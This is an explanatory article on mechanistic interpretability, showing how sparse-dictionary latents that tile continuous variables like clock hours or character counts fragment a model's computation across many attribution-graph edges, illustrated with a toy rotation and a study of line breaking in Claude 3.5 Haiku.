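# How manifold tiling obscures computation in circuit and attribution-graph analyses

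## Background: latents, attribution graphs and continuous variables

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of neural networks compute their outputs. For language models, one of its main tools is the attribution graph, a diagram that shows, for one prompt, which internal parts led the model to its next word and how those parts affected each other. These parts come from a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network that researchers train to break the model's activity into pieces a person can label. This approach suits things that are either present or absent, such as a mention of Texas, but quantities are harder to handle. A dictionary often divides a single number, date or length among many pieces that each cover a short range of values, which the literature calls tiling.

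### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keep a long vector of numbers for each one. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so researchers often talk about directions, planes and curves in "activation space".

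MLP layers and attention heads do the adding. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one token position at a time and passes its input through nonlinear neurons. An attention head moves information between positions. Its QK circuit determines the attention pattern, which is how much each position draws on each earlier one, and its OV circuit determines what the head copies across. For a given attention pattern, the copying is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output. The construction of attribution graphs depends on this linearity.

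The neurons of the MLP layers are hard to label because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many of them.

### Sparse dictionaries and transcoders

A sparse dictionary is an attempt to undo the jumble. The kind that matters most for circuits is the transcoder, which researchers train to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Write x for the vector that enters the layer and y for the vector that the layer adds back. The transcoder computes

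a = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc is a direction, and multiplying it by x measures how far x points that way. JumpReLU keeps the result if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up one output direction for each nonzero entry of a, scaled by that entry. A latent is a unit with an encoder direction that it detects, a decoder direction that it writes when active, and an activation that measures how strongly it fires. Many papers call these units "features". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses that word because it suggests a computational role, while "latent" leaves open whether the unit matches anything the model uses.

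Training minimizes the sum of the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖² and a penalty on the activations. The penalty makes the activations sparse, so only a few of the dictionary's many latents fire on any token. A sparse autoencoder has the same encoder-decoder structure but reconstructs its own input, so its latents describe what that vector contains. A transcoder's latents can serve as steps in a circuit because the transcoder approximates what a layer does.

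Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents take their input at one layer and contribute to the reconstructed output of that layer and of every later one:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

Cross-layer transcoders shorten attribution graphs. Models often amplify the same information repeatedly across layers, and a single-layer transcoder represents each repetition as a new latent. On an analogy prompt whose answer is Denmark, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into the first layer. The collapsed graph is easier to follow but less faithful to the order of the model's computation.

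Their largest dictionary for Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, of which an average of 235 fire per token. Their largest for an 18-layer research model has 10 million, of which an average of 88 fire. Academic groups can now train smaller versions. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 latents per layer on the open model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, using one machine with eight GPUs.

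### From a transcoder to a graph

A replacement model substitutes the transcoder's reconstruction for every MLP layer. By itself, it only roughly matches the original model. On a test set of prompts that the original 18-layer model completed correctly but without too much confidence, the best replacement model predicted the same next token half the time.

For a single prompt, researchers can build a local replacement model that gives exactly the same outputs as the original. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors (the numbers by which each layer rescales its input), and freeze these at the recorded values. They also add back the transcoder's error at each layer and position. The latents' thresholds are then the only nonlinearity in the local replacement model.

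The graph is a picture of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active latents (each at a particular token position), the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms that make up for the transcoder's mistakes, and the likeliest next tokens. An edge from a source latent s to a target latent t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the strength with which the source's decoder drives the target's encoder. For a transcoder that covers one layer, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) factors this weight into three parts, w(s→t) = dᵀ J e, with d the source's decoder direction, e the target's encoder direction, and J the matrix that carries a vector from the one place to the other once attention and normalisation are frozen. A cross-layer latent has one such term for each layer it writes to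 on the way, and the terms add.

J includes every linear path between the two latents. The direct path along the residual stream contributes the inner product of the decoder and encoder vectors to the virtual weight, and this is the same on every prompt. Contributions through attention heads also scale with the attention pattern, so they vary between prompts.

Under the edge formula, a source latent with activation 4 and virtual weight 0.5 contributes 2 to its target. A latent with activation zero contributes nothing and does not appear in the graph, however large its virtual weights. Because everything between latents is linear, the edges into an active latent add up (biases aside) to its input just before the threshold, so together they fully explain what made it fire.

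Complete accounts are long. The unpruned graph of even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers cut it down. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale, so that the edges into any one node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix M. Its powers M², M³ and so on give the strength of paths with two steps, three steps and more, and the total influence of each node on each other node is

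B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

They keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, though short prompts can produce smaller ones. The pruned graph for one prompt that asked for an acronym had 55 nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) instead limits the graph before drawing it, computing edges only for the 7,500 most influential latents because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

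An attribution graph can have tens of thousands of edges, so analysts look for the strongest paths and group similar latents into "supernodes". Sometimes this gives a clear explanation of the computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, latents for Dallas feed latents for Texas, which join with latents for "capital" to promote the answer, Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, this explanation is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas latents in the original model and activated latents for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

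That is the method at its best, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One known gap is that attention patterns are frozen, so a graph shows what a head copied but not why the head attended where it did. Recovering that requires a separate technique, QK attribution.

### Variables that vary continuously

Unlike the concept of Texas, the hour of the day is a continuous variable. Two in the afternoon is close to three and far from midnight, and 23:00 is followed by 0:00. Suppose a model represents the hour h by the point (cos 2πh/24, sin 2πh/24) in some plane of its activation space. The hours then lie on a circle, like the numbers on a 24-hour clock face, and nearby times have nearby activations. A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space that represents a continuous variable in this way.

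The clock face is an illustration, and real models may arrange hours differently. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and found that activations on the name of the day varied with the time mainly along a single axis. Curves are better documented for other variables. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that the small model GPT-2 represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve, in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99), and the months of the year around a loop.

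Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe "manifold" as partly a convention and partly a hope, because researchers have only a finite set of points and a curve drawn through them. The stretches between the points may not represent anything in the model. Days of the week are the standard example of a circle, and Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, saw some sign that the circle was continuous. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" sat a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" a little towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that clock times moved the points by 6.3 degrees or less, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy", which have nothing to do with time, moved the points about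 as much. They conclude that the seven days behave like separate states that happen to sit in a ring.

A sparse dictionary could cover the plane of the clock face with a few latents that fire at every hour, in varying proportions. It could also cover the circle in pieces, as dictionaries often do. For example, it might have eight latents centred on midnight, 03:00, 06:00 and so on, each firing only within three hours of its centre. This is tiling, which means covering a feature manifold with latents that each respond to a limited, overlapping range of the variable. A latent's tuning curve is its average activation plotted against the hour. The curve for the 15:00 latent rises from zero at noon to a peak at 15:00, then falls back to zero at 18:00.

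At 14:00 two of the eight latents are active, the one for 15:00 more strongly than the one for noon. The time can be read from the two together but not from either alone. If each latent's encoder and decoder both point at its centre on the circle, and its activation is the amount by which its match with the input exceeds the cut-off at three hours, the decoder's sum for 14:00 points at about 13:53. So the dictionary preserves the circle rather well, but as a set of short overlapping pieces, and nothing in the list of latents marks them as parts of one object.

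Both terms come from neuroscience, where place cells in the hippocampus tile the space an animal moves through, each firing in its own small region. Tuning curves measured in language models are less regular than in the clock face example. Bhalla and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B and plotted the most active latents against the year. The curves were smooth, overlapping bumps, as expected, but many latents peaked once every ten years because they followed the final digit, while others followed the decade. A sparsity penalty can favour tiling. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the loss fell slightly as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. The effect depends on the data, since the tiling did not appear when the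 points also varied in distance from the centre.

This matters for circuits mainly because models sometimes operate on a quantity instead of just looking it up. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and its later layers convert the 14 to February. The paper finds the same addition mechanism at work on weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Such an operation applies one rule to every starting value, but an attribution graph has no node for the variable itself, such as "the hour" or "the month". It has nodes only for the tiles active on one prompt, with edges from tile to tile.

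## Why one rotation or comparison becomes many edges

Suppose a model has to add three hours to a time. On a 24-hour clock face, each hour takes up 15 degrees, so adding three hours is a 45-degree rotation whatever the starting time. A tiled dictionary before the rotation represents the starting time with eight source latents, and another after it represents the result with eight target latents. Both sets have centres every three hours from midnight to 21:00.

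### One rotation between two tiled circles

Let source latent i sit at angle θ_i on the circle, so that its decoder is the unit vector d_i = (cos θ_i, sin θ_i). Let target latent j sit at θ_j, with encoder e_j = (cos θ_j, sin θ_j). Between them lies a rotation R by some angle φ. It might come from the OV circuit of an attention head, or from target encoders that point φ away from the value they stand for. The algebra is the same either way. R carries d_i to the unit vector at angle θ_i + φ, and the inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so the virtual weight is

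w(i→j) = e_j · R d_i = cos(θ_j − θ_i − φ)

Only φ in the matrix of weights describes the model's operation. θ_i and θ_j are just the angles at which the dictionary's latents happen to lie.

With φ = 45°, each source latent has these weights to the eight targets:

| Target is later than source by | 0 h | 3 h | 6 h | 9 h | 12 h | 15 h | 18 h | 21 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 |

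Every source has the same row of weights, shifted round to its own position. Each row has three positive weights, three negative and two zero, so 24 of the 64 weights are positive, 24 are negative and 16 are zero.

An attribution graph shows only the part of this matrix that one prompt uses. Take a prompt where the time is 01:30, which is 22.5° on the circle. The source latents for midnight and 03:00 fire equally. Give each an activation of 0.54, which makes their two decoders add up exactly to the input (2 × 0.54 × cos 22.5° = 1). The rotation moves this point to 67.5°, or 04:30. Each target latent then receives the cosine of its distance from 04:30. That is 0.92 for the 03:00 and 06:00 latents, 0.38 for midnight and 09:00, and a negative number for the other four. With any threshold between 0.38 and 0.92, only 03:00 and 06:00 fire. The graph has four edges, each the product of an activation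 and a virtual weight:

| Edge | Strength | Taken alone, looks like |
|---|---|---|
| midnight → 03:00 | 0.54 × 1 = 0.54 | adding three hours |
| midnight → 06:00 | 0.54 × 0.71 = 0.38 | adding six hours |
| 03:00 → 03:00 | 0.54 × 0.71 = 0.38 | adding nothing |
| 03:00 → 06:00 | 0.54 × 1 = 0.54 | adding three hours |

Two of the four edges suggest the wrong sum, although both are correct entries in the graph. For example, the 03:00 target gets 0.38 of its 0.92 input from the 03:00 source. A reader who labels the edges one at a time then has to explain why 03:00 promotes 03:00 in a circuit that adds three hours. Pruning won't remove this edge, because it supplies 41% of its target's input.

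Moving the starting time three hours later, to 04:30, shifts all four edges by one latent. Eight such prompts, the last at 22:30, produce 32 edges in total. The eight edges that run from a latent to the one three hours later each appear twice, and the other sixteen appear once, so there are 24 distinct edges. These are exactly the 24 positive weights, though no single graph contains more than four of them. Someone who pooled the eight graphs would have a list of 24 arrows between labelled times that would look very much like a table the model had memorised.

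A finer dictionary makes the list of weights longer, even though the rotation is still 45 degrees. With 16 latents on each side, 22.5° apart, there are 16 × 16 = 256 weights, four times as many as before. Of these, 112 are positive, 112 are negative and 32 are zero. If the new latents are narrow enough that only two fire at once on each side, a single graph still has four edges, and the sixteen prompts halfway between neighbouring latents together produce 48 distinct edges. If the latents keep their old width, four fire at once on each side and a single graph has sixteen edges.

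Because cos(A − B) = cos A cos B + sin A sin B, every row of the matrix is a mixture of the same two patterns, a cosine and a sine. All the weights pass through one plane, so the matrix has rank two however many latents the dictionary contains.

### Curves that are not flat circles

Few models will be this simple. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. They found that the model represents the count along a twisting curve in about six dimensions, which takes more than a cosine to describe. Ten latents are spread along the curve, with two or three active at a time.

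Gurnee and colleagues give a construction that shows what takes its place. Start with n points round a circle, and ask for vectors that are similar when the points are neighbours and unrelated when they are far apart. The table of similarities is circulant, which means that each row is the row above moved along by one. In n dimensions there is a linear map that sends every vector to the next one. Now squeeze the vectors into a few dimensions, keeping as much of the similarity as possible. The best way to do this keeps the strongest Fourier components of the similarity pattern, and the map that slides each point to the next survives the squeeze. For latents placed at these points, and an operation that shifts the value by s steps, the virtual weight becomes

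w(i→j) = f(j − i − s)

where f is a sum of cosines of different frequencies, with a main peak and some ripples on either side. So a richer curve needs a longer description than one angle, but the description is still one profile f and one shift s, and it stays that size however many latents the dictionary has.

This depends on the curve's shape. Gurnee and colleagues point out that for most strongly curved embeddings, no linear map shifts every point along the curve. The weights for those embeddings may depend on more than the difference. Haiku's curve is close to the Fourier form. Fourier components explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of the best possible components.

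Years earlier, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described weights of this kind between ordinary neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Many of its neurons are rotated or recoloured copies of each other, such as curve detectors in ten orientations. Between two layers of hue detectors, each neuron excites the one for the same hue, inhibits those for slightly different hues, and has almost no connection to those for very different hues. Early curve detectors excite late ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. In symbols, W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)), where T is a change applied to both neurons, such as turning each by 90 degrees. The hue weights depend on the difference between hues, but they don't follow a cosine, which would be most negative for opposite hues. Olah and colleagues chose especially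 clean neurons for these illustrations, and others in the network have messier weights.

### Comparing two values inside an attention head

Adding three hours needs only one input. A comparison needs two, and attention heads are well suited to it, because a head scores every earlier position against the current one. Suppose a head has to find an earlier time in the text that is three hours before the time at the current position. Call the residual stream vector at the current position (the query side) x_q and the one at an earlier position (the key side) x_k. The head's attention score is

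s = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k / √d

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices and d is the head's dimension. A function called the softmax then turns the scores for all earlier positions into the attention pattern.

The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. If W_QK acts on the clock plane as a rotation by φ, then for a query time at angle α and a key time at angle β the score is cos(α − β − φ), leaving out the constant. It peaks when the query is exactly φ ahead of the key. A single rotation followed by an inner product therefore compares any two times on the clock. Gurnee and colleagues note that this comparison would not work for numbers stored along a straight line, because the head would multiply the two values and the product would keep growing instead of peaking where they match.

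Now describe both sides with latents. Each vector is a sum of decoder directions scaled by activations, plus a bias and whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Multiplying the two sums gives

s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a′_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d′_j) / √d + terms that involve a bias or an error

where a and d belong to the query side and a′ and d′ to the key side. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the score in nearly this form and separates each term into two parts, a fixed potential for the pair of latents and the two activations that scale it on a given prompt. For tiled latents on the clock face, the fixed potentials are the same cosines as before.

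When the query time is 04:30 and the key time is 01:30, the match is perfect and the score is 1. Two query latents and two key latents each fire at 0.54, so the score is the sum of four terms, 0.29, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.21, each less than a third of the total. The two largest terms pair "query near 03:00" with "key near midnight" and "query near 06:00" with "key near 03:00", which look like two separate rules.

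Comparison spreads over more edges than addition does. When the model adds three hours, the source latents determine which targets fire, so only 24 of the 64 pairs are ever active together. The two sides of a comparison can take any values, so all 64 pairs can occur, and 48 of them contribute to the score. Comparison also uses the negative weights. If the key time is 13:30 instead of 01:30, four negative terms sum to a score of −1, and the head attends elsewhere.

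Researchers were breaking up attention scores this way before anyone applied the method to large production models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) did it for a small transformer that plays Othello, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) pointed out that the coefficient for each pair of latents does not depend on the input. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest treatment in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They call the terms QK attributions and list them by magnitude for a chosen head and pair of positions.

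In one of Kamath and colleagues' cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku compares numbers. Asked "18+5=23?", it answers yes, and if the 5 becomes a 6 it answers no. The researchers found no clear sign that the model works out the sum and checks it against 23, as they had expected. On the token "23" there are latents for numbers separated by an interval of 5. In one set of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, these latents interact positively with the latents for "5" on the second number and negatively with those for "6". In another set, the discordance heads, the signs are reversed. The same heads check whether a banana is yellow. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the heads' query input, the model's answer changed from yes to no.

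They also noticed that the eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. These eigenvalues are computed from the matrix alone, so they provide evidence about the comparison that isn't split across latents, whichever dictionary is used.

QK attributions explain only the attention scores. An attention pattern also depends on how the scores at different positions compare in the softmax, so the reason for a low score at another position may matter just as much. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which change the linear maps according to where the tokens are, so a latent pair's coefficient is no longer one fixed number. The lists of pairs are also long, since 100 active latents at each position give a single head 10,000 latent pairs for every pair of positions.

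### Fragmentation and omission

An ordinary attribution graph contains none of these terms, because it holds the attention pattern fixed. Suppose our head gives 90% of its attention to the token "01:30" and copies information from there. The copied information appears as edges, each multiplied by 0.9. That 0.9 depends as much on the latents for 04:30 at the current position as on the token being attended to, but no edge represents those latents' effect on it.

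Ameisen and colleagues give several examples of what this leaves out. One prompt says "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph's explanation is a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", which doesn't show why the model attended to that token. Kamath and colleagues used QK attributions to explain the attention and found heads that attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents on the earlier "Sally", only inside the QK circuits of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

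Tiling hides a computation in a different way, by splitting it across many edges. In the clock example, the graph contains every part of the rotation that acted on the prompt. The two edges into the 03:00 latent, 0.54 and 0.38, add up to its full input of 0.92. But the graph doesn't show that four edges on this prompt and four on the next are samples of one function. Gurnee and colleagues say such a description carries a "complexity tax" because it is true and understandable but more complicated than it needs to be. I'd call this fragmentation, to distinguish it from omission, where the terms are missing.

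Grouping the right edges can reassemble a fragmented computation, but it cannot recover a comparison that has no edges. Checking that the edges into a latent add up to its input does not reveal the omission, because with attention frozen they add up even when an important step is missing. In the graph for the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for example, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph cannot show.

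To add the missing comparisons, an analyst first has to know which heads an edge runs through. Between latents several layers apart, the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. The contribution of head h to the edge from latent s to latent t, which they call its head loading, is then

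a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h

where v_s and v_t are the latents' decoder directions, O_h V_h is the head's OV circuit, and attention_h is how much the target's position attends to the source's. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, as they are with transcoders, and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

QK attributions that restore a comparison may well split it across multiple pairs of latents. When Gurnee and colleagues applied them to the heads that detect the end of a line, the top pair matched a latent for "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" with one for "the current character count is 35–50".

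### Interference weights

Many virtual weights aren't part of any computation the model needs. Superposition forces the directions of different concepts to overlap, so each decoder points a little towards unrelated encoders. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) demonstrates this with a toy network that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions and tries to recover each one. Ideally every feature would connect only to itself, but the trained network also has weights between different features. These interference weights either leave its accuracy unchanged or reduce it. In a second copy trained from a different random start, the useful weights were again positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to the first copy's.

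Size does not distinguish interference weights from useful ones. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer in which the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Writing out every virtual weight expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million weights. Deleting the 70% of these with the least effect on the output raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats.

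Tiled edges look similar to interference weights in a list because both are numerous and individually puzzling. But the latents that tiled edges connect fire together on ordinary inputs, and the computation needs the weights between them. When the latents on both sides are sorted by the peaks of their tuning curves, the weights of a tiled rotation are also constant along each diagonal of the matrix, and there is no reason to expect this pattern in interference weights.

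But a tiled family has idle weights too. In the clock example the strongest negative weight from the midnight source, −1, goes to the 15:00 target, and the two never fire together when the model adds three hours. All 24 negative weights could go without changing any of the eight results. This makes trouble for a standard remedy. To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the source fires when the target does:

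ERA(i→j) = E[a_i when j is active, otherwise 0] × w(i→j)

Expected residual attribution (ERA) averages over the data. Over the eight clock prompts, each equally common, the negative weights vanish. The pairs three hours apart fire together on two prompts and the other positive pairs on one, so the side weights shrink from 71% of the main weight to 35%. The filter works as intended, but the result looks more like a table than the original matrix did because the negative half of the cosine is gone.

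Removing interference still leaves many weights. Turner and colleagues found that nearly half (47.6%) of a random sample of their virtual weights helped the model on average. They suspect that the latents are a poor basis for describing this model, since a network can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. They suggest factoring tokens into languages or parts of speech instead. They did not study tiling, but the clock is a small example of the same problem, with 24 useful weights between latents but only one angle in the plane.

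### Latents that differ in meaning

Other families of similar latents have dense edges because they divide up contexts instead of a range of values. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each "say during" latent fired on only some of them, perhaps because each represents a different kind of context in which the word comes next. In a graph, such a family can look just like a set of tiles, because several latents have nearly the same label and parallel edges to the same output. But no variable puts these latents in order, and their edges are not fragments of a rotation.

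QK attributions can cause a similar confusion. Given a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends in "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two interactions behind the attention score. "Mary" latents on the query side matched "token after Mary" latents on the key side, and "name of an aunt or uncle" latents on both sides matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak. The tiled clock comparison also has two strong pairs, but its cross terms are 71% as large as the main ones because neighbouring tiles overlap. Both matrices have a rank of at least two, so rank alone would not distinguish them.

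Plotting tuning curves is a more direct check. If the latents are tiles, their peaks move along the variable from one latent to the next. If they differ in meaning, their curves overlap or have no clear peak, and something other than the variable distinguishes them. A family of latents can both tile a variable and differ in meaning. Among the character-count latents in Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found three that cover roughly characters 20 to 45 of the line. One fires for lines of any width, one fires more strongly in documents with long lines, and one fires more strongly close to the end of the line. Sorting by character count would place all three together, even though the third also depends on how much room is left.

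## Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku: the same computation as edges and as geometry

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, with a new line wherever the next word would not fit. A language model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. Its input is a list of token IDs with no character counts, so it has to compute how long the current line is, how long lines in this document can be, and how long the next word will be. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, first with latents and then with curves, so their study allows a direct comparison of the two descriptions in a real model.

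They made their test data by removing every newline from ordinary prose and rewrapping it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### The attribution graph

The paper's main example is a passage about choosing a chemical element, wrapped at 50 characters. The third line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so the correct prediction is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

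The prompt never states the line-length limit. Its first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so a reader can infer only that the limit is between 49 and 52. Gurnee and colleagues do not settle how well the model combines such clues.

The graph for this prompt has three stages. On the final word, "called", two latents for the character count are active. One fires between roughly 35 and 55 characters, and the other between roughly 45 and 65. On the newline tokens, other latents represent the width of the line that has just ended. About a third of the way through the model, the count and width latents together activate boundary detectors, which represent the distance from the line limit. These fire near the end of a line whatever the next word is.

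The model takes the next word into account at the last stage. A "say aluminum" latent and a boundary detector are the two largest inputs to a "break predictor", a latent that fires when the next word would overrun the line. The break predictor influences the output more than any other latent in the graph, making a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. The model also has break suppressors, which fire when the next word only just fits.

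This explains one prompt well, but it is weakest at the step from count and width to distance, which happens in the QK circuits of attention heads. The researchers' first graph had edges from the previous newline to the "predict newline" latents, but the comparison appeared only in the QK attributions, as pairs of latents that each match a range of counts with a range of widths. These pairs don't show that the same head would work just as well on lines of 120 characters, where different latents fire.

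### The character count as a curve

The tuning curves of the ten character-count latents get wider as the count rises, so the model distinguishes 10 from 15 more sharply than 110 from 115. To see what the latents cover, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The points form something like a helix in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the other three.

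The researchers also reconstructed the 150 averages using only the ten latents. The reconstruction followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' decoder directions, like a curve drawn through a few fixed points.

A linear probe, which fits one direction that predicts the count, would have missed the curve. After one of the earliest layers, it explains 98.5% of the variation (R² = 0.985). This doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line, because a probe can fit well whenever the curve climbs steadily in one direction, regardless of how it bends in the others.

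The count is also only an estimate. When the researchers trained 150 probes, one for each value, the predictions were typically off by about five characters. Later layers make the estimate more precise.

The bends affect the weights between latents. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for more distant counts have negative similarity, and those for counts still further apart have positive similarity again. Gurnee and colleagues call this rippled profile, described earlier, "ringing", and it can also be seen as interference between the latents. An analyst who reads the weights one at a time would find connections between counts that there is no reason to connect.

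### How the model builds the count

Several attention heads produce the curve together. In the model's first layer, five heads contribute most of it, and each writes along a nearly straight ray. The rays point in different directions, so their sum is curved.

Each head first attends to the previous newline, then switches to the recent text after a certain number of tokens. Suppose a head attends to the newline for s tokens and can then spread its attention over at most r tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so the head writes an estimate of about 4s characters while it attends to the newline, and about 4(s + r) once it no longer attends to the newline at all. It also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. One head switches after about four tokens, so its first estimate is about 16 characters. Others switch later, and together the heads cover the length of the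 line.

The five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer, for eleven in total, raises this to 0.97. The second-layer heads work similarly but also use the first layer's estimate. Gurnee and colleagues set the MLP layers aside because attention affected the count representation about four times as much.

The paper calls this the most complicated mechanism it studies, and neither description of it is very tidy. The geometric one has to explain each head separately. The other relies on latents for token length, which are rough, overlapping categories such as short, medium and long words, and some common tokens activate none of them.

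### Comparing the count with the width

Geometry simplifies the comparison step the most. The researchers trained another 150 probes for the line width, which the model represents on newline tokens. In the residual stream, a count and a width match best when they are equal, but their directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After the vectors pass through the query and key matrices of what the researchers call a boundary head, the best match has a cosine similarity of nearly 1 and pairs each count with a slightly larger width. In a random head from the same layer, the two sets of vectors show almost no relationship.

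The head's QK circuit slides one curve along the other by a fixed offset. When the count is a little below the width, the two vectors line up and the head attends to the newline. This works at any width because the offset is the same all along the curve. In the toy clock, a rotation by a fixed angle had the same effect.

With only the first boundary head, the model could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because the head's output would be about the same for both. The model instead uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. The first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies almost on a line, which is expected if the head copies much the same vector from the newline every time and only the amount of attention varies. The sum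 of the outputs is a curve in two dimensions, with the possible distances evenly spaced along it. Gurnee and colleagues found one boundary head, predicted that there had to be more, and then found them.

The model doesn't store the count as a length along one direction, partly because a head would then multiply the count by the line width, and that product doesn't peak where the two match. A count of 42 would score 2,100 on a 50-character line and 4,200 on a 100-character line, so the head would attend more strongly to the newline when the limit was 58 characters away than when it was 8 away.

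This argument has a gap, because a head can compare the count with the width with a second dimension and without a curve. If the residual stream contains a direction of constant strength, the head can multiply both the count and the width by that constant and subtract the second product from the first. The score then rises steadily as the line fills up.

Gurnee and colleagues' other argument, about resolution, is a more persuasive reason for the curve. To keep 150 evenly spaced counts distinguishable along a ray, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. But a transformer rescales its vectors before each layer, which removes most differences in length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and point in different directions. The argument also fits the smaller representation of the characters remaining, which the researchers studied only for distances below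 40, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

### The decision to break the line

In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The word doesn't fit if its length exceeds the remaining space, so on a graph with one quantity on each axis, a diagonal line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A plane separates the same cases in the model's activation space.

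The researchers derived the plane from average activations and tested it on real text, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. This means the plane scores a random position where a newline comes next above a random position where one doesn't 91% of the time. Some errors come from the model's predictions of the next word, and some from the simplicity of the classifier, which uses only three dimensions.

The result shows that the model could make most of the decision using a plane, but not that it relies on that plane alone. Gurnee and colleagues think another mechanism must handle words that span several tokens. They also found evidence against one alternative, in which the model moves the probability of every word that is too long to fit onto the newline. The model's predictions at the end of a line differed from its predictions for the same text without newlines in ways that this would not explain.

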